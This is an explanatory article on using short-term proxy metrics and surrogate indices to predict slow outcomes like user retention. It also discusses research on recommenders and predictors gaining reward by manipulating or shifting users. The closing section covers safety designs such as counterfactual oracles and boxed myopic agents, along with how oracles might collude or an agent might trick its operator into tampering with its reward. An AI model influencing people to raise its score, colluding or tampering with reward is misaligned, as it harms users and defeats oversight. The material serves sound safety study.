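# Short-term proxy metrics for slow outcomes, and the incentive to influence them

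## Slow outcomes, quick proxies and the incentive to influence

A short-term proxy metric is a measurement that a team takes soon after changing a product, to use in place of a result it could observe only much later. Medical researchers do something similar when they judge a heart drug by cholesterol levels rather than by heart disease. Online platforms have come to depend on these metrics because their engineers change the service constantly, while what the platforms want most, for people to keep using the service and paying for it, takes months to observe.

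Statisticians and economists have mostly studied whether the quick measurement predicts the slow result. Some AI safety researchers have a different concern about the same arrangements. A system that learns from feedback about people can sometimes improve its score by changing those people, but it can learn to do so only if the effect of the change reaches it as feedback. A proxy that arrives within a week is much better feedback than a result that arrives months later. That is why people use proxies, but it may also make it easier for the system to learn to influence people.

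### A video service with a 60-day goal

A video service might want its new users to still be active 60 days after they join. Activity on day 60 is the slow outcome, and the proxy is the number of days a user watched something in the first week. The resolution delay, which is the time between an action and when its outcome is known, is 60 days for the slow outcome and seven days for the proxy.

Suppose engineers have built a new version of the recommender, the program that picks which titles each user sees. To find out whether it is better, they run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign new users to the old or new version and compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the recommender.

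After a week, the team knows that users of the new version were active on more days. To estimate the effect on day-60 activity, it can compute a surrogate index, a prediction of the slow outcome from one or more proxies and whatever else the service knows about the user. Suppose that among past users, 40% of those active on two days of their first week were still active on day 60, compared with 70% of those active on five days. If the new version moves one user in ten from two days to five, the index predicts a gain of three percentage points in 60-day activity. The prediction holds only under the surrogacy assumption, which is that once first-week activity and prior characteristics are known, knowing which version a user got would not improve the prediction of day-60 activity.

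Often the proxy is an early measurement of the slow outcome itself, called an autosurrogate. For example, the share of users active on day 7 can stand in for the share active on day 60. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied an autosurrogate at Netflix that used a member's daily values over the first 14 days of a test to predict the same member's daily average over 63 days.

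### Why teams do not wait

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent account of how platforms handle this. It reports on a daylong workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The standard problem they considered, a larger version of the video service's, is to use seven days of clicks, likes, comments, return visits and similar data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months from now.

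Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Booking.com has reported more than 25,000 a year, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta "hundreds of thousands". A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most run for two weeks or less. The length depends on how people use the product. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. At least seven platforms also run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, and Facebook ran one on notifications for more than a year. But the participants all agreed that typical tests were too short to observe the outcomes that platforms care about most.

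Waiting for the slow outcome takes more than 60 days, because users join a test gradually. If the video service enrols new users evenly over four weeks, it has everybody's first-week count on day 35 but doesn't have everybody's day-60 result until day 88. On day 67, only a quarter of the users have reached their 60th day. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) describes almost the same situation, in which a streaming service enrols users over twelve weeks and wants to judge a recommender by 90-day retention. At a review in month four, the service knows the retention of about a third of the users and the first-week engagement of all of them.

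Long tests also limit how many tests a company can run. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Netflix could raise its testing capacity by as much as 300% by moving from a two-month cycle to a two-week one, though they doubted it could use all of that capacity well. Still, a team that waits two months for each result gives up many other tests it could have run, and most of its users wait that long for any real improvement.

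### Selection and training

People can use a proxy to choose which version of a system to keep, usually by A/B testing each new version against the current one. This repeated choice is the selection loop. The proxy can also be used to train a model directly, as the label the model learns to predict or the reward it learns to obtain. The model's parameters then change repeatedly in response to feedback on its own outputs, in a process called the training loop.

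Netflix's GenRec, a recommendation ranker built on a large language model, has both a training loop and a selection loop. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company wants the ranker to serve long-term satisfaction, but that the true long-term metrics are "noisy and delayed". Netflix therefore uses separate reward models, fitted to historical data, to estimate how closely short-term behaviour goes with long-term outcomes. They give a higher value to viewing that tends to bring members back or lead them to other parts of the catalogue. These estimates serve as a proxy in the training loop, where each example is weighted by these and other reward signals, so the ranker's parameters change more for examples the reward models favour. In the selection loop, Netflix gave the finished ranker about 10% of its traffic for four weeks and compared it with the production system.

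The new ranker improved Netflix's core online metric by 0.006%, which was statistically significant at the company's scale. A selection loop can then act on effects this small, including ones that nobody had in mind when they built the system.

The loops differ in how much human judgment comes between the number and the decision. Sigerson and colleagues report that estimated effects are one of several inputs into a launch decision. A product manager who dislikes how a version got its result can refuse to ship it. A training algorithm applies its update to whatever number it gets. It also needs far more feedback, and sooner. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty at Spotify, which wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing over the following 60 days. A show released last week has no 60-day data yet, so an algorithm that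 waits for the full reward learns slowly. Using a quick substitute speeds up learning, but the algorithm then learns about a slightly different outcome.

A model trained on clicks can pick up more than how to get clicks, because somebody chose it over its rivals, probably using a longer-term measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that this outer cycle of training, retraining and tuning might favor long-term manipulative strategies even when each model optimizes only short-term metrics. This seems plausible, since a team can keep the most profitable of many versions without knowing why it was profitable.

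### What a system gains by influencing people

An influence incentive is the gain in score a system can get by changing people or events rather than by predicting or serving them better. This gain depends on what the score measures. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss function, the number that training minimises, can encourage accurate predictions or favourable outcomes, and these lead to quite different kinds of influence.

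Suppose the video service has a model that estimates each new user's probability of being active on day 60, and it hands out reminders and discounts according to the estimate. Half of the users stay. A model that has no information about individual users does best by predicting 0.5 for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 0.1 for everyone would be much less accurate on the same users, with an error of 0.41. But if the service gives up on users who score 0.1, and nine in ten then leave, the error drops to 0.09 because the service's response to the forecast made it come true.

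Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the loss of a newly deployed model into two parts in a way that makes this visible. Write $\theta$ for the new model, $\phi$ for the one now in use, and $D(\cdot)$ for the data that people generate while a given model is running. Then

$$\text{loss after deployment} = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

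The term before the bracket is the new model's error on people as they behave today, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the change in people, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" to mean lowering this term. In the example the sum is 0.41 + (0.09 − 0.41) = 0.09, so steering more than makes up for the model having learned nothing.

A model that predicted 0.9, and somehow caused nine in ten users to stay, would also have an error of 0.09. Rewarding accuracy therefore creates an incentive to make users predictable, whether they stay or leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same kind of incentive in a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender can improve its score by driving away those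 who are harder to predict.

A recommender whose reward is the number of days a user is active in the first week gains from raising that number, not from predictability itself. Better suggestions raise it, but so might sending a reminder on every quiet day or recommending many serials that break off mid-scene, and a day of watching earns the same reward whatever the cause. The recommender may also influence more than a week's habits. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders with long-horizon training have an incentive to shift what users want, so that the users become easier to satisfy.

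Illegitimate gains are fairly easy to identify for the predictor, whose job was only to forecast, but hard to identify for the recommender, whose job is to affect what people watch. Krueger and colleagues do not treat such influence as bad in itself. Their example of good influence is a collision alarm, which changes the events it predicts.

Real systems often mix the two scores. GenRec is scored on how accurately it predicts which titles members engaged with, but reward models set how much each example counts. With a surrogate index, the two scores come in sequence. Analysts first fit the index to predict past users' outcomes accurately, and then a team ships whatever raises the index or trains a recommender to raise it.

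### Present, revealed and pursued

A system that would gain from influencing people may not learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues define terms for this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it performs the behaviour.

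The forecast of 0.1 shows that an incentive can exist without ordinary training responding to it. Deploying that model would cut the error from 0.25 to 0.09. But ordinary training fits a model to a log of past users, half of whom stayed, and on that log 0.1 has a much larger error than 0.5. Training never compares the outcomes that each forecast would produce. An A/B test that gave each model its own users and kept the more accurate one would make this comparison, and it would select the 0.1 model. Both procedures use the same score, so one cannot tell from the score alone which incentives a system will respond to.

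A model may fail to act on a revealed incentive because it is too weak to find the behaviour or because another behaviour yields more reward. A recommender that shows no sign of manipulating anybody may therefore have no incentive to do so, an incentive that its training cannot detect, or a revealed incentive that it has not yet managed to act on, and these cases look the same from outside. Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour, since a system with nothing to gain from changing people's tastes may still change them by accident.

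Delay is one thing that could keep an incentive hidden. The A/B test between the two forecasts takes 60 days to show which was more accurate, so a team that decides after two weeks never sees the result that would have favoured 0.1. Similarly, a recommender that learns only from last week's log never learns what happened by day 60. This protection, if it is one, lasts only while the slow outcome stays out of the feedback. If the service stores its logs and trains on them two months later, the feedback will include that outcome. Slow learning would still count as learning, because the definition of a revealed incentive allows for as much training experience as the learner needs.

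Suppose the service replaces day-60 activity with the number of active days in the first week. Both the people choosing versions and the model in training then get feedback in seven days instead of two months. If the delay was hiding an influence incentive, does the quicker proxy reveal it? And does the incentive then apply to the proxy, so that the recommender increases first-week activity without getting better at keeping users until day 60?

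## Statistical theory of when a proxy can stand in for a slow outcome

A recommender that raises first-week activity may or may not keep more users until day 60, depending on why active users tend to stay. If watching on more days gives people reasons to come back, getting them to watch more will keep more of them. But if people with a lot of free time both watch more and stay longer, getting busy people to watch on one more day may keep hardly any of them. Past data on activity and retention can look the same in both cases. Medical statisticians faced this problem in clinical trials long before online platforms did, and platforms have borrowed their methods.

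### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when a quick measurement can replace the true outcome of a clinical trial. His central condition is the surrogacy assumption without adjusting for prior characteristics. For example, users of the video service who were active on exactly four days of their first week should be equally likely to be active on day 60 whether they had the new recommender or the old one. The same should hold for any other number of active days.

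Prentice wanted a valid test of whether a treatment has an effect. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) distinguishes this from using a proxy to estimate the effect's size. Platforms usually need the size as well, because they must weigh a gain in retention against its drawbacks.

Checking the condition requires data on the treatment, the proxy and the outcome for the same people. A team that already has all three for a new recommender doesn't need the proxy. So in practice, a team can check the condition on old treatments but has to assume it holds for the new one.

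### Building the surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) turns Prentice's condition into a method for estimating long-term effects before anyone has observed them. The method combines an experimental sample, which lacks long-term outcomes, with an observational sample, which has those outcomes but lacks treatment assignments. For the video service, these would be this month's A/B test and last year's users.

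| Sample | Treatment $W$ | Proxies $S$ | Prior characteristics $X$ | Slow outcome $Y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | known | known | known | missing |
| Observational | missing | known | known | known |

The analyst starts with last year's users and regresses the slow outcome on the proxies and prior characteristics. This gives the surrogate index, which is the average outcome of past users with a given set of values:

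$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ P=\text{obs}\,]$$

Here $P$ indicates which sample a person belongs to. The analyst then computes $\mu$ for every user in the A/B test and averages it separately for the new and old versions. The difference between the two averages is the estimated long-term effect.

With a linear regression and random assignment, the predicted effect on the slow outcome is found by multiplying the effect on each proxy by its regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose a new version raises the number of active days by 0.2 and the number of titles finished by 0.5, and the regression coefficients are 4 points of retention per active day and 1 point per title. The predicted effect on retention is 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 points. Without an index, the team would have to decide how much a finished title matters compared with an active day.

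The method needs three assumptions. The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of", and everything after the bar is held fixed. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes a user would have with and without the treatment, and $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ are the corresponding proxies.

Unconfounded treatment means that, among people with the same prior characteristics, the choice of who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would turn out:

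$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp \big(Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)\big) \mid X,\ P=\text{exp}$$

An A/B test guarantees this by assigning users at random.

Surrogacy is Prentice's condition with the prior characteristics included:

$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S,\ X,\ P=\text{exp}$$

Comparability means that people with the same proxies and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both samples:

$$P \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S,\ X$$

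Comparability could fail if last year's users had fewer rival services to leave for. Athey and colleagues say that earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. There must also be past users who resemble the ones in the test. If the new version raises activity to levels that no past user reached, the regression has no data on outcomes at those levels.

One can see what each assumption does by working out the average outcome under the new version, leaving out $X$ to keep the notation short:

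$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid \text{exp}] &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid W=1,\text{exp}\,]\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,W=1,\text{exp}]\ \big|\ W=1,\text{exp}\,\big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,\text{exp}]\ \big|\ W=1,\text{exp}\,\big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mu(S)\ \big|\ W=1,\text{exp}\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses random assignment, and the second averages over the values of the proxy. The third uses surrogacy to drop $W$ from the inner average, and the fourth uses comparability to replace the users in the test with past users. The same steps give the average for the old version, and subtracting that from the average for the new version gives the effect.

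Athey and colleagues prove that no amount of data in this setting could show that the three independence conditions, taken together, are false, because neither sample contains both the treatment and the outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note more generally that data cannot identify most of the criteria statisticians have proposed for a good surrogate.

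If surrogacy or comparability fails, the method still estimates the treatment's effect on the index. A team can report that a new version raised a weighted combination of early behaviours, but it can't conclude that the version raised retention by the same amount.

### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tried the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California that a randomized trial had evaluated in the late 1980s. The slow outcome was the share of quarters over the following nine years in which a person had a job. In Riverside, 4,405 people got the programme and 1,040 did not. The programme raised average employment there by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

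They imitated the two-sample setting by hiding Riverside's long-term outcomes and using 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the observational sample, ignoring which of them had received the programme. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. They also computed the autosurrogate, which here is the average effect on employment so far.

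| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index (points) | Average effect so far (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The autosurrogate estimate was almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded. The index could allow for the fading because the observational sample showed how weakly early employment predicted later employment.

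The abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports a 35% reduction in standard errors. The published standard errors are 0.6 points for the six-quarter index and 1.0 for the direct estimate from all 36 quarters, which is consistent with 35% allowing for rounding. The index can be more precise despite using less data because it replaces each person's actual employment record with a prediction, which leaves out the later luck that the proxies don't explain. However, the smaller standard error doesn't include any error from a false assumption.

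That error could be large. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from the assumptions.

Since the trial had recorded everything, Athey and colleagues could test both assumptions. Surrogacy did well at six quarters. Once they accounted for the proxies, the programme predicted a further 0.4 points of employment (standard error 0.8). Comparability failed, with a gap of 1.1 points between Riverside and the other counties ($t = -3.0$). This isn't very surprising, as Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find while the other counties put more into training. The index still got close to the right answer, partly by luck.

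There are two more reasons to be cautious. First, the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contribute 11.7 × 6/36 ≈ 2 of its 6.4 points, so nearly a third of the average had already been observed. Second, an analyst at the time wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough, and would have predicted about half the true effect after only two. To address this second problem, Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Several are needed because, as Margueritte and colleagues show, under mild assumptions one can rescale any single proxy that the treatment affects so that it reproduces the average effect in one experiment.

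### When the proxy gives the wrong sign

A proxy can give the wrong direction for a treatment's effect on the outcome, as well as the wrong size. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that a treatment can make the outcome worse even when the treatment improves the proxy and improving the proxy improves the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox, and showed that it could occur even with proxies that met the formal criteria of the time.

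The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. These beats, which some patients have after a heart attack, start in the lower chambers of the heart and are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress them. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reports that the investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs were sure to improve the proxy.

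Encainide and flecainide suppressed the rhythm disturbances that doctors were measuring but led to more deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The excess deaths were from arrhythmia and from shock after a new heart attack, and *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) describes the mechanism as unknown.

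*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger of such a reversal. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the proxy? Might the proxy and the outcome be correlated only because something else causes both? And might the people whose proxy the treatment changes be different from the people whose outcome depends on the proxy?

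The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose 80% of the video service's users are committed subscribers who will stay however much they watch. The other 20% are wavering, and each extra active day raises their chance of staying by 10 points. Averaged over all users, an extra active day causes a 2-point rise in retention. Now a new version increases committed users' activity by one day and reduces wavering users' activity by half a day. Average activity rises by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 days, which at 2 points per day predicts a gain of 1.4 points. Retention instead falls by 1 point, because the only users whose retention depends on activity became less active. An index that accounted for which users were wavering would predict this correctly, so the prior characteristics matter as much as the proxies.

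### A worked example with notifications

The other two problems often occur together. Suppose the service's past data show 5 points more retention for each extra active day, but only 2 of those points are causal. The other 3 arise because people with more free time both watch more and stay longer. The service now tests extra notifications. They raise activity by 0.5 days, but they also annoy people, which directly costs 1.5 points of retention. Then

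$$\text{index} = 0.5 \times 5 = +2.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{truth} = 0.5 \times 2 - 1.5 = -0.5 \text{ points}.$$

The index's prediction is 3 points too high. Half of that error is confounding, since the index counts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points as an effect of the added half-day when they are due to free time. The other 1.5 points come from annoyance, which affects the outcome without going through the proxy. Correcting only one of these errors would lower the prediction to +1.0, and the team would still launch a feature that loses users.

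Although the service assigned the notifications at random, confounding arises when one compares users with the same activity. Suppose free time alone determines how active a user would be without notifications. Among users who were active on four days, those who got notifications would have been active on only 3.5 without them. They have less free time than the other four-day users, which lowers their chance of staying by 1.5 points, and the annoyance of the notifications lowers it by another 1.5. At every level of activity, notified users are therefore 3 points less likely to stay than the others, which violates surrogacy.

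Athey and colleagues give a general formula for this error when comparability holds:

$$\text{truth} - \text{index} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\big\{\mu(S,1,X)-\mu(S,0,X)\big\}\cdot\frac{\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))}{\rho(X)\,(1-\rho(X))}\right]$$

The braces contain the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same proxies, which is −3 points in the example. $\rho(X)$ is the share of people with characteristics $X$ who got the treatment, and $\rho(S,X)$ is the share among those who also have proxies $S$. If the treatment changes the proxies so much that one can tell from them who got it, $\rho(S,X)$ is close to 0 or 1 and the fraction is small. But most platform experiments barely move their metrics. The two shares are then almost equal, the fraction is close to one, and nearly the whole gap ends up in the error. (In the notification example the error is the full 3 points, because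 comparability fails a little too: last year's users got no extra notifications.)

This is a particular problem for platforms. Even when activity changes only slightly, the slow outcome may change more through other routes, so a small change in activity doesn't show that the overall effect is harmless.

### Using past experiments to remove confounding

A company that has run hundreds of experiments can use them to estimate how much an extra active day raises retention. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) treats each past experiment as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in the proxy that is unrelated to free time or any other hidden cause. Random assignment gives each arm about the same mix of busy and idle people, so if one arm is more active, the treatment is probably the reason, and the team can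 measure how much retention rose along with activity. Past experiments that affected retention only through activity would give a slope of 2 points per day rather than 5.

An ordinary regression across experiments doesn't recover that slope, because random assignment balances free time only on average. An arm that happens to get more people with free time will have both higher activity and higher retention. These chance differences follow the confounded slope of 5. If they vary as much as the true effects on activity do, the estimated slope is 3.5, halfway between the two slopes. If their variance is three times as large, the estimate is 4.25. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce this bias, because each one has its own chance differences.

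Bibaut and colleagues remove this bias by randomly splitting the users in each arm into groups and comparing activity in one group with retention in another. Both groups got the same treatment, so its effect shows up in both. If one group has more idle people by chance, the other is no more likely to, so the chance differences cancel out over many experiments. The calculation needs only group averages, which a platform can easily store for every test it runs.

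The method assumes that an extra day of activity has about the same effect on retention whichever users a treatment reaches. That assumption fails for the committed and wavering subscribers above unless the data distinguish them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) allows the effect of an extra day to depend on how active the user already is. Its assumptions hold, for example, when activity and the hidden cause affect retention separately and their effects add together.

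In the 2023 method, other short-term measurements can stand in for effects that bypass activity, as long as those measurements are rich enough and past experiments varied them enough. For example, the service could record how many people switch notifications off. If earlier experiments had annoyed users to different degrees, the service could estimate how much annoyance lowers the slow outcome and include that in the index. A service that had only tested changes to its suggestions could not estimate this, and its corrected index would still predict a gain of 1 point from the notifications.

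### Adjusting for a hidden cause without past experiments

A team without a set of past experiments can try the method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026). It uses the same two samples as the ordinary index, plus two extra measurements that reflect the hidden cause. We call these measurements markers to distinguish them from the short-term proxies.

The first marker must reflect the hidden cause without affecting the treatment or the proxies or being affected by them. The second must carry no further information about the slow outcome once one knows the proxies, the prior characteristics and the hidden cause. Writing $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the markers, the analyst looks for a function $h$ that satisfies

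$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid M_2,S,X,\text{obs}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,h(M_1,S,X) \mid M_2,S,X,\text{obs}\,]$$

and then averages $h$ by treatment arm, just as one would average the ordinary index. The second marker helps to separate what the proxies do from what the hidden cause does, even though nobody observes the hidden cause itself.

Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The slow outcome was weekly earnings in the fourth year, and the proxies were earnings and employment in the second and third years. The effect measured in the trial was $15.30 a week. The ordinary index predicted $7.05, while the proximal index predicted $16.43. Adding the two markers to the ordinary index as control variables raised its prediction only to $7.30.

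They explain that training keeps people out of work for a while, so low early earnings can be an investment. But in the observational data, people with low early earnings tend to have lower ability and to earn less later. In the ordinary index, time spent in training therefore counts as a bad sign.

The result is encouraging, but it is much less certain than it looks from the two point estimates. The proximal estimate has a standard error of $7.92, so its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the ordinary index's estimate. The markers were a high-school equivalency certificate and having English as a first language, and a person's first language may itself affect later earnings. Hung and Chen also made both samples by randomly splitting a single trial, which guaranteed that they were comparable. A platform comparing this month's users with last year's would not have that guarantee.

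The proximal index still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies. Neither sample records both the treatment and the outcome, so the data cannot be used to detect any other effect. In the notifications example, even a perfect adjustment for free time would not account for the 1.5 points of annoyance.

### Changes that keep acting after the test

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the ordinary surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a short treatment, whereas a platform deciding on a launch wants the effect of a treatment that continues. A job-training programme is an example of a short treatment, while new recommenders and notifications usually stay in place after the test.

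The later effect of a one-week treatment can be very different from that of a continuing one. Suppose a service's notifications add half a day of activity each week, and half of any week's gain carries over to the next. If the service stops them after one week, the gain shrinks to less than 0.01 days by week eight. If it keeps sending them, the gain in week eight is almost a full day. Past users who happened to be active in their first week resemble users whose notifications stopped after one week, so an index based on those past users predicts almost no effect in week eight, even if the notifications continue.

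Huang and colleagues handle this by linking shorter steps. They use the weeks of the test to estimate how one period's metrics lead to the next while the treatment continues, and then apply that relationship repeatedly to reach the later period. This requires a stronger version of surrogacy. At each linking point, the metrics measured then must capture everything about the earlier treatment that matters for later outcomes:

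$$(Y_{t'},S_{t'}) \perp\!\!\!\perp W_{1:t} \mid S_t,\ X \qquad \text{for } t' > t$$

The pattern must also stay the same after the test ends. That is doubtful in the first weeks of a new feature, when people may use it because it is new or may not yet have learned to use it well. Annoyance that builds up slowly would also change the pattern, unless it shows up early in one of the metrics.

Huang and colleagues used the early weeks of two experiments on WeChat, a Chinese social network, to predict later effects, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. Each experiment had more than a million users. On average, their method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler approaches, one assuming that the effect stays constant and the other extending it with a standard time-series model. Its mean squared error was no higher. This is better evidence for platforms than a job-training trial,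 although both experiments come from one company and much of the bias remained.

### Treatments chosen because they move the index

All of these methods rely on assumptions about a particular treatment, so surrogacy can hold for one recommender and fail for the next, even if the proxies, users and regression are the same. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, and clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement also gets clicks, but it doesn't make anybody want the product, so an index based on clicks predicts sales that don't happen. They compare this with teaching to the test, where pupils' scores rise by more than their long-run prospects do.

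Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second proxy would probably reveal the problem with this advertisement, since people who clicked out of curiosity tend to leave quickly. But an advertiser who then looked for ways to raise both numbers might find an advertisement that sends people to a slow and confusing website. The index would be just as wrong about that advertisement, and the past data would be the same as before.

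The theory takes the treatment $W$ as given and makes no assumption about how it was chosen. That may be a reasonable simplification for a job-training programme designed without the index in mind. But a team that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the highest index, or trains a recommender to raise the index directly, is choosing $W$ by its effect on the index. It will therefore tend to favour treatments whose benefits the index overstates. The index can fail for a new version found this way even if it was accurate for every version the service tried before.

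## Theory of what delay prevents and what a proxy restores

Waiting for day-60 results might stop a team from training or selecting recommenders that influence users, depending on how the delay interferes with learning. The team may replace a model before its outcomes arrive. The outcome may follow so many actions that none of them gets much credit. Or the team may have time for only a few rounds of selection each year.

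### How a delay could protect users

Replacing the video service's recommender every week protects users only if the service also keeps old outcomes out of later models' training data. A model launched on 1 March is gone by the time its first users reach day 60, so the service never updates it on who stayed. But a model that trains on the stored logs in May can still learn from the March model's results. If serials that break off mid-scene kept people subscribed, the new model will learn to recommend them. A platform that cares about retention has good reason to include those outcomes.

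Spreading the credit is a stronger protection, at least against the training loop. A user may get hundreds of recommendations before day 60, and the single outcome on that day is the feedback on all of them. Suppose half of all users stay, and one manipulative recommendation raises a user's chance of staying by 0.01 percentage points. By the standard sample-size formula, a test would need about 390 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. A learning algorithm that tries to credit single recommendations faces the same noise. But if the effects add up, a version of the recommender that makes 100 such recommendations to every user raises retention by a full percentage point, which a test can detect with about 39,000 users per group. An A/B test compares whole versions, so it doesn't need to identify which recommendations caused the increase.

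Waiting for a slow outcome limits how many rounds of selection a team can run, but this is not much of an obstacle for a platform that runs tens of thousands of tests a year, because it can test many versions in each round. A team that waits 60 days for each result can choose a new version about six times a year, while a seven-day proxy allows 52 choices. If users enrol over four weeks, as in the earlier example, a round takes 88 days with the slow outcome and 35 with the proxy, so the team gets about four rounds a year with the slow outcome and ten with the proxy. If the quality of versions follows a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. One round with 100 versions therefore improves quality more than four rounds with two versions each.

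All three mechanisms slow learning but don't stop it. With enough users, logs and tests, a service can eventually reinforce influence on day-60 activity, so the incentive is "revealed" in Krueger and colleagues' terms.

### Safety proposals that cut off feedback

AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to stop a system from benefiting from its influence on the world. Their designs permanently cut the system off from certain feedback, whereas a delay only postpones that feedback.

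In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. If it earns reward for accurate predictions, it could gain by giving answers that change what people do. In their "counterfactual oracle", most answers earn nothing, because the operators shut the system down before anyone reads them. Occasionally a random draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the prediction and gives a reward. The oracle therefore earns reward only when nobody could have acted on its answer. That reward may come months later, for example if the question is about a share price in three months' time, but the design would be just as safe if the reward came at once.

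One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure would make it correct (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle has no reason to give that answer, but its published predictions are wrong. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a causal graph. No path in the graph leads from the actual world, where people read the answer, to the reward, so the system gains nothing by changing that world.

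A longer delay increases the risk in another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, an oracle that chooses from a short list of harmless answers and gets its reward after people act on its choice. Anyone combining answers from several such oracles should settle each reward before asking the next question. Otherwise, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and both gain from the result.

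*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a "boxed myopic" agent, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts only to maximise reward within the current episode, which ends when the door opens. Its actions can't affect the outside world until it has received all of that reward, so it has no incentive to influence events there. If the reward came two months after the door opened, outside events could affect it, and the agent could have an incentive to influence them.

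Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent must also learn that outside events can't affect its reward. It might instead model its reward as whatever number the computer has stored, and could then see a benefit in tricking the operator into having someone tamper with the memory later. To address this, they penalize models of the world that use more memory, and prove that the agent will probably end up with a harmless model if harmful models need more memory than harmless ones. Their agent is far too demanding to build, so the result is about an ideal design.

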